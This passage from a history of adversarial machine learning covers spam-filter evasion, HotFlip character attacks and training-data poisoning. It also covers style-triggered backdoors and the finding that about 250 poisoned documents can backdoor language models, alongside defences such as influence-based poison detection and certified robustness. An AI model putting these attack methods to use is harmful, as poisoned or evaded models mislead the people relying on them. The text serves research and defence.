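The search for the smallest change has the same form as the minimum cost camouflage of Dalvi and colleagues, since both minimise the cost of the changes needed to get a chosen label. The cost represents lost sales in spam and how visible the changes are in a picture. A spammer makes a few large changes by adding whole words, while an attacker altering a picture can change every pixel slightly.

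Linear classifiers were vulnerable to these small changes too. When Szegedy and colleagues attacked a linear digit classifier, they needed an average change of 0.062 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two neural networks. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.14, but also raised its error rate on ordinary digits from 7.4% to 20%. Lowd and Meek had expected the same trade-off in spam filters. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that people often treated the weakness as a flaw of deep networks, even though linear classifiers share it.

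Szegedy and colleagues also tried an early form of adversarial training. They kept adding new adversarial examples to the training data of a small digit-recognition network, and its error rate on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error rate of 1.6% with only a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. They presented adversarial training as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and did not report whether the network resisted new attacks.

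The adversary-aware filter of 2004 had a similar aim to adversarial training, but did not train on disguised messages. Lowd and Meek's retraining experiment was closer, but it used a fixed word list, whereas adversarial training keeps generating attacks against the model as it changes. This was slow at first because each new example required a long search. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced a much faster attack that needs only one gradient step.

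ACRE also anticipated later black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little about the model but can query it. Biggio and Roli count *Adversarial Learning* among the pioneering work on such attacks. They add that every attacker starts with some knowledge; for example, someone attacking a malware detector must have some idea which changes to a file could affect its answer.

Many later attackers query the target to train a substitute, then hope that inputs which fool the substitute will also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues had found that such inputs sometimes carry over from one network to another. Among their three nonlinear digit networks, between 2% and 20% of the examples made for one network fooled another, while somewhat stronger random noise did so less than 1% of the time. Papernot and colleagues did better in 2016 with substitutes that, according to Tramèr and colleagues,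 agreed with the target only about 80% of the time but still produced adversarial examples that fooled it with high probability. An ACRE attacker queries the target throughout and can guarantee a cost close to the minimum, but only for the types of classifier the theory covers.

### The dispute over when the field began

Biggio and Roli complain that a growing number of papers implicitly date adversarial machine learning to 2014, when work by Szegedy and colleagues appeared at a conference. They point out that a major machine learning conference had already hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007, and that a special issue of a journal followed. They credit Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek, with the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters, which were disguised spam messages. In their view, deep learning researchers were rediscovering what others had already explored.

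Biggio and Roli have a stake in this history because they co-wrote the 2013 gradient attack paper, which they credit with the first adversarial examples for handwritten digits against nonlinear classifiers. But the publication dates support their main point, and the methods are similar. Their case is weaker on what was new in 2013, since no spam experiment had shown that a change too small to see could fool a deep network.

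Vassilev and colleagues, in the NIST report, credit both Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek with early evasion attacks on spam filters, but date both to 2004. Lowd and Meek did their work in the summer of 2004, according to Lowd's web page *Research*, which may explain the wrong date.

Other recent authors still start with the image work. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation of the phenomenon. That is defensible if the term covers only changes people cannot see, since anyone would notice nine extra words in an email, but wrong if it covers any input altered to fool a model. Tramèr and colleagues overlooked the image work instead, citing both of Lowd and Meek's papers but not Szegedy and colleagues in a 2016 security conference paper.

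### Smallest change or strongest attack

Biggio and Roli also object to testing a model's security by looking for the smallest change that fools it, because a real attacker has little reason to stop there. If nine good words barely get a spam past the filter and the spammer can add twenty, the extra words help in case the filter changes or the spammer has misjudged it. Biggio and Roli recommend setting a limit on how much an attacker may change, using the strongest attack within that limit, and repeating the test with higher limits. This can reveal that the more accurate of two classifiers is easier to fool, as Lowd and Meek found with their maximum entropy filter.

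Measuring the minimal cost still has advantages. The tester does not have to choose a limit in advance, and a spammer who loses sales with every edit has a reason to change as little as possible. If the attacker knows the model exactly, both methods give the same information. For example, the share of spam that needs nine words or fewer equals the share that the best nine-word attack can get through. If the attacker is unsure about the model, the results differ, and the strongest permitted attack is the more realistic test.

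## Lowd's later work on text models and training data

The spammer in Lowd's 2005 work knew little about the filter and had to learn about it by sending messages. In 2017, Lowd and three colleagues instead studied an attacker who knows every parameter of a neural network that classifies text. Most of his security research since then has been about attackers who tamper with training data.

### HotFlip

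In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) looked for small character changes that make a news classifier assign a story to the wrong subject. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about the township of Soweto switched the network's label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

The network represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for that character. Replacing character *a* with *b* therefore lowers one slot by 1 and raises another by 1. The gradient shows how quickly the network's loss *J*, a measure of its error, would rise as the value in each slot rises. The estimated effect of the swap is

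∂*J*/∂*x*_b − ∂*J*/∂*x*_a.

If the derivative at the end of "mood" is 0.2 for "d" and 1.5 for "P", replacing "d" with "P" should raise the loss by about 1.3. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the derivatives for every slot, so the attacker can compare all possible swaps at once. Trying them one by one on a 200-character text, with an alphabet of 70 characters, would take 13,800 queries.

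The estimate is approximate, so the attacker recalculates the gradient after each change, as in the earlier gradient attacks, and keeps the ten most promising sets of changes at every step instead of only the best.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on a network trained on 120,000 news stories in four subjects. The attacker could alter up to 10% of a story's characters. On more than 90% of the stories, the attack made the network give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence. The changes lowered the median accuracy of crowd workers only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

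Swapping whole words was harder, because replacing "good" with "bad", for example, also changes the correct answer. Under strict rules to preserve the meaning, the researchers could fool a movie-review classifier with one or two swaps on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

The attack was fast enough to use in adversarial training. The table compares networks trained in different ways when the attacker can only replace characters.

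| Training | Errors on ordinary stories | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes chosen by queries | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the network's internal representation of characters | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip examples helped most, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attributed this mainly to the attacker searching more thoroughly in the final test than during training.

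Few real attackers know a model this well, but assuming they do lets a defender look for the worst damage they could cause. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested an attacker who could only query the model and who did much less harm. That attacker tried random character changes, however, so the comparison does not show what a more careful query attack could achieve.

### Later uses of HotFlip

Ebrahimi and colleagues traced their subject back to the spam papers of 2004 and 2005, and other researchers soon built on HotFlip. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) calls HotFlip very popular and says it inspired a 2019 attack by Wallace and colleagues, who looked for universal triggers, short pieces of text that cause errors when added to many different inputs.

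*OutFlip* (2021) uses HotFlip's formula to generate requests outside a system's subject area, which help the system learn to recognise requests it was not built to handle. Lowd's group also extended the character attack to machine translation. In an example from the University of Oregon's *Faculty Profile*, changing a few characters in the German word for "psychotherapist" made a system translate it as "psychopath". Researchers later used gradient-guided text searches on large language models, including to find inputs that defeat the models' safety training.

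### Poisoning a filter that retrains

All these attacks leave the trained model unchanged. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the training data were clean, and Lowd and Meek had proposed countering good word attacks by retraining often on new mail. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit such retraining and make the spam filter SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of the training messages.

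Their attack uses good words to make the filter block legitimate mail instead of letting spam through. The attacker sends spam full of words that occur in legitimate mail. When the filter trains on these messages, correctly labeled as spam, it learns to treat those words as signs of spam. It then blocks so much legitimate mail that the user stops using it.

A small calculation shows why 1% can be enough. Suppose a naive Bayes filter trains on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "meeting" occurs in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. The word's weight is log(0.1%/1%), or −2.3. After 100 attack messages containing the word are added to the spam, it occurs in 105 of 5,100 spam messages, and its weight rises to about +0.7. If each attack message contains a whole dictionary, the weights of thousands of words rise at once.

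Nelson and colleagues built attack messages from an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and then from 90,000 common words from Usenet discussions. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and misspellings. But the attack messages were so long that when the Usenet version made up 2% of the messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail. A filter that limited how much it learned from any one message would be harder to poison this way.

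A more selective version blocks one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker fills spam with words the bid is likely to contain. When the attacker used 300 messages and correctly guessed 30% of the words in each target email, the filter changed its decision on 60% of the targets.

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that trained small filters with and without each new message and rejected messages that did too much harm. In a preliminary test, it caught every dictionary-attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the selective attack, because that attack affects a future email that is not in the test set.

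### Influence estimation

Influence estimation makes a similar comparison for a single prediction. The simplest measure in Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, is leave-one-out influence. For a training example *z*ᵢ and a test input *z*, it is

*I*(*z*ᵢ, *z*) = *L*(*z*; *D* without *z*ᵢ) − *L*(*z*; *D*),

where *L*(*z*; *D*) is the loss on *z* of a model trained on the data *D*. If the loss is 0.2 with all the data and 0.9 without one example, that example's influence is 0.7. A negative influence means that the example made the prediction worse.

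With *n* training examples, the exact calculation requires training *n* + 1 models, or more if training involves chance, since two models trained on the same data can then make different predictions. The calculation can also miss an attack. If someone inserts 50 near-copies of one example, removing any single copy changes almost nothing, because the other 49 remain.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey organises the field around seven methods. Leave-one-out, downsampling and the Shapley value retrain the model on different parts of the data. Influence functions, representer points, TracIn and HyDRA use gradients instead. The survey compares the methods' assumptions and how much computation they need. For example, the computation for an exact Shapley value doubles with each added training example, while influence functions rely on convexity, a mathematical condition that deep networks do not meet.

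The survey, which appeared in a journal in 2024, is a guide for researchers and practitioners choosing a method. Lowd's group drew on it in 2023 to explain why some poisoned examples affect a model more than others. He has also worked on reducing the computation needed for retraining. ML Anthology's list of his papers, *Lowd, Daniel*, includes a 2021 paper with Jonathan Brophy on machine unlearning, which removes an example's effect from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

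### Finding an attack's target

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) tried to work out which prediction an attacker wanted to change. Knowing the target can reveal the attacker's aims and perhaps identity. In a similar project, described in the University of Oregon profile, Lowd aimed to identify the software spammers use to disguise their messages.

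The method builds on TracIn. During training, each example's gradient determines how that example would change the model's parameters. If that change would reduce the loss on the test input, the example has a positive influence. TracIn estimates this influence by taking the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test input's gradient at several points in training and adding up the results.

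Hammoudeh and Lowd noticed that the dot product of gradients underrates examples the model has learned well, because their gradients are small. Poisoned examples are often among them. Suppose the test input's gradient is (1, 0), a poisoned example's is (0.01, 0) and a clean example's is (1, 1). The dot products with the test input's gradient are 0.01 for the poisoned example and 1 for the clean one, so the clean example seems 100 times as influential, even though the poisoned example's gradient points in the same direction as the test input's. Their renormalised version divides each gradient by its length, which changes the scores to 1 for the poisoned example and 0.71 for the clean one.

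They first tried this on 10,000 photos of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The trained network classified every new zero as an airplane. None of the four existing estimators they tried consistently ranked the added zeros among the five most influential examples, but all the renormalised versions did.

The defender finds a target by calculating how much each training example influenced each suspicious prediction. A target has an unusual cluster of strong influences, whereas an ordinary prediction has mostly weak ones. The defender removes the examples in that cluster and retrains the model, repeating both steps until the prediction changes.

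Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on four published attacks. Two of them planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The other two changed the prediction for one unaltered input. The text attack, also by Wallace and colleagues, added 50 examples to a training set of 67,349. The method identified the targets almost perfectly in three attacks, and ranked the target first about three times out of four in the image poisoning attack.

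The next table shows what happened when they cleaned the training data for a randomly chosen target.

| Attack | Success before cleaning | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed | Change in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Text poisoning | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
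| Image poisoning | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

Cleaning always stops the attack on the chosen target, because it continues until the model's prediction for that target changes. The small loss of clean data and the effect on other inputs are better evidence that the method works. Cleaning for one target cut the speech backdoor's success rate across all targets from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's from 90.5% to 11.9%.

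They also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it and designed image poison to have a low influence score. On a scale where 1 is perfect, target identification fell only from 0.86 to 0.78. But the attacker had to approximate the score, and a better approximation might do more damage. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that the method can fail if the attack uses very few examples, if its examples make up a large share of the data (say 10%), or if they look no more influential than clean ones.

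### Defences with guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a given prediction. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) developed such defences for models that predict numbers. One version splits the training data into separate blocks, trains a model on each and takes the median prediction.

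Suppose five models predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and their median must not exceed 5.4. An attacker who inserts or deletes one training example can corrupt only one model. However large that model's prediction becomes, at least three of the five predictions stay below 5.4, and so does the median. Two changes could corrupt two models and push the median over the limit, so the guarantee covers only one change.

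On house prices in Ames, their best ensemble guaranteed that half of its predictions would stay within 15% of the true price if an attacker changed up to 1% of the training data. The tests behind this figure covered only deletions. The guarantee still helps against an attacker who only inserts examples, because if no deletion of that size can push a prediction out of range, the prediction would also have been in range without the attacker's examples.

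In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) divided the features, rather than the training examples, among the models. Altering one feature can then change only one model's vote, whether the attacker alters it in the training data, the test input or both, so a single guarantee applies to evasion, poisoning and backdoor attacks. If seven models vote for one label and two for another, the attacker must change three votes to reverse the result, so the guarantee holds for up to two altered features.

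The median guarantee was four features on weather data and three on the Ames house prices. The best earlier method reached one on each and covered only evasion. Even so, a guarantee this small would do little against a spammer who can add nine good words. In their work on finding targets, Hammoudeh and Lowd also note that some certified defences cause up to ten times as many errors on clean data.

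### Backdoors in writing style

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) studies backdoors whose trigger is a writing style, such as biblical English. Language models make such text easy to produce. The poisoned examples carry correct labels, so checking the labels does not expose them. With poison equal to 1% of the training data, the biblical style made a movie-review classifier give the attacker's chosen label 92% of the time, compared with 19% for an earlier method using the same style.

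Existing defences often failed. Wencong You and colleagues then tried adding text in the attacker's style, with the correct, non-target label, to the training data and retraining the model. In tests of a stronger version of the attack, this cut the biblical trigger's success rate from 96.7% to 50.7% on movie reviews and from 99.9% to 4.8% on a collection of abusive messages. They report that their defence beat all the others, but on news stories one older defence cut the same attack's success rate to 17.6%, compared with 37.7% for theirs. Like the retraining of 2005, their defence requires the defender to find examples of the attack first.

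*Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), by another group, describes this study as parallel work, so neither builds on the other. According to that paper, using a language model's own style as the trigger makes the attack harder to notice but much less effective. The criticism fits You and colleagues' plain rewrites, which succeeded only 39.7% of the time on movie reviews, but not their biblical-style ones.

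Researchers had usually used automated scores to measure how noticeable a backdoor was. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, You and Lowd (2025) asked seven students to pick out the poisoned reviews from a set of movie reviews, half of them poisoned. The students missed only 22% of the reviews in which an attacker had inserted a fixed, out-of-place sentence, yet one automated score rated that attack the closest to the original text. With subtler style triggers, the students missed between 45% and 76%, and those attacks still succeeded at least 72% of the time. The poison in these tests equalled 5% of the training data, which is a lot for an attacker to control. The students knew they were looking for poison, though, and people checking real data might miss more.

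You and Lowd found current defences unreliable, and several did not reduce the attacks at all. In the abstract of a talk for Oregon State University's *AI Seminar*, Lowd says the gap between human judgement and automated detection reveals "fundamental limitations in current defensive measures". He also says the subtle attacks are virtually indistinguishable from normal text to human reviewers, which overstates the results, since the students caught between 24% and 55% of these attacks. The abstract also mentions newer work on prompts that manipulate coding assistants into writing insecure programs.

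### Poisoning large language models

Lowd's backdoor experiments used classifiers far smaller than today's language models, and attacks that poisoned a fixed percentage of the training data. If an attacker always needed to poison 1%, attacking a model trained on billions of documents would take tens of millions of poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number needed hardly grows with the size of the training set.

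They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest dataset was 43 times the smallest. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model to a task. They built on earlier research on poisoning the initial training of language models, which had assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the data. Their study therefore shares a subject with Lowd's work but belongs to a different line of research.

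*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) concludes that larger models may be easier to poison, because the attacker's task stays the same while there is more training data in which to hide poisoned documents. This is plausible if developers do not screen the added data more strictly. But the largest model in the experiments had only 13 billion parameters, and the main backdoor just made models produce gibberish. A backdoor that causes more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned documents, or later training before release might remove it.

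Hammoudeh and Lowd's influence method is, in principle, suited to finding a few hundred documents that strongly affect one behaviour. But the largest text model in their main tests had 125 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of Souly and colleagues' largest. The method also needs gradients for every training example at several points in training, which would take an extremely large amount of computation for a dataset of 260 billion tokens.
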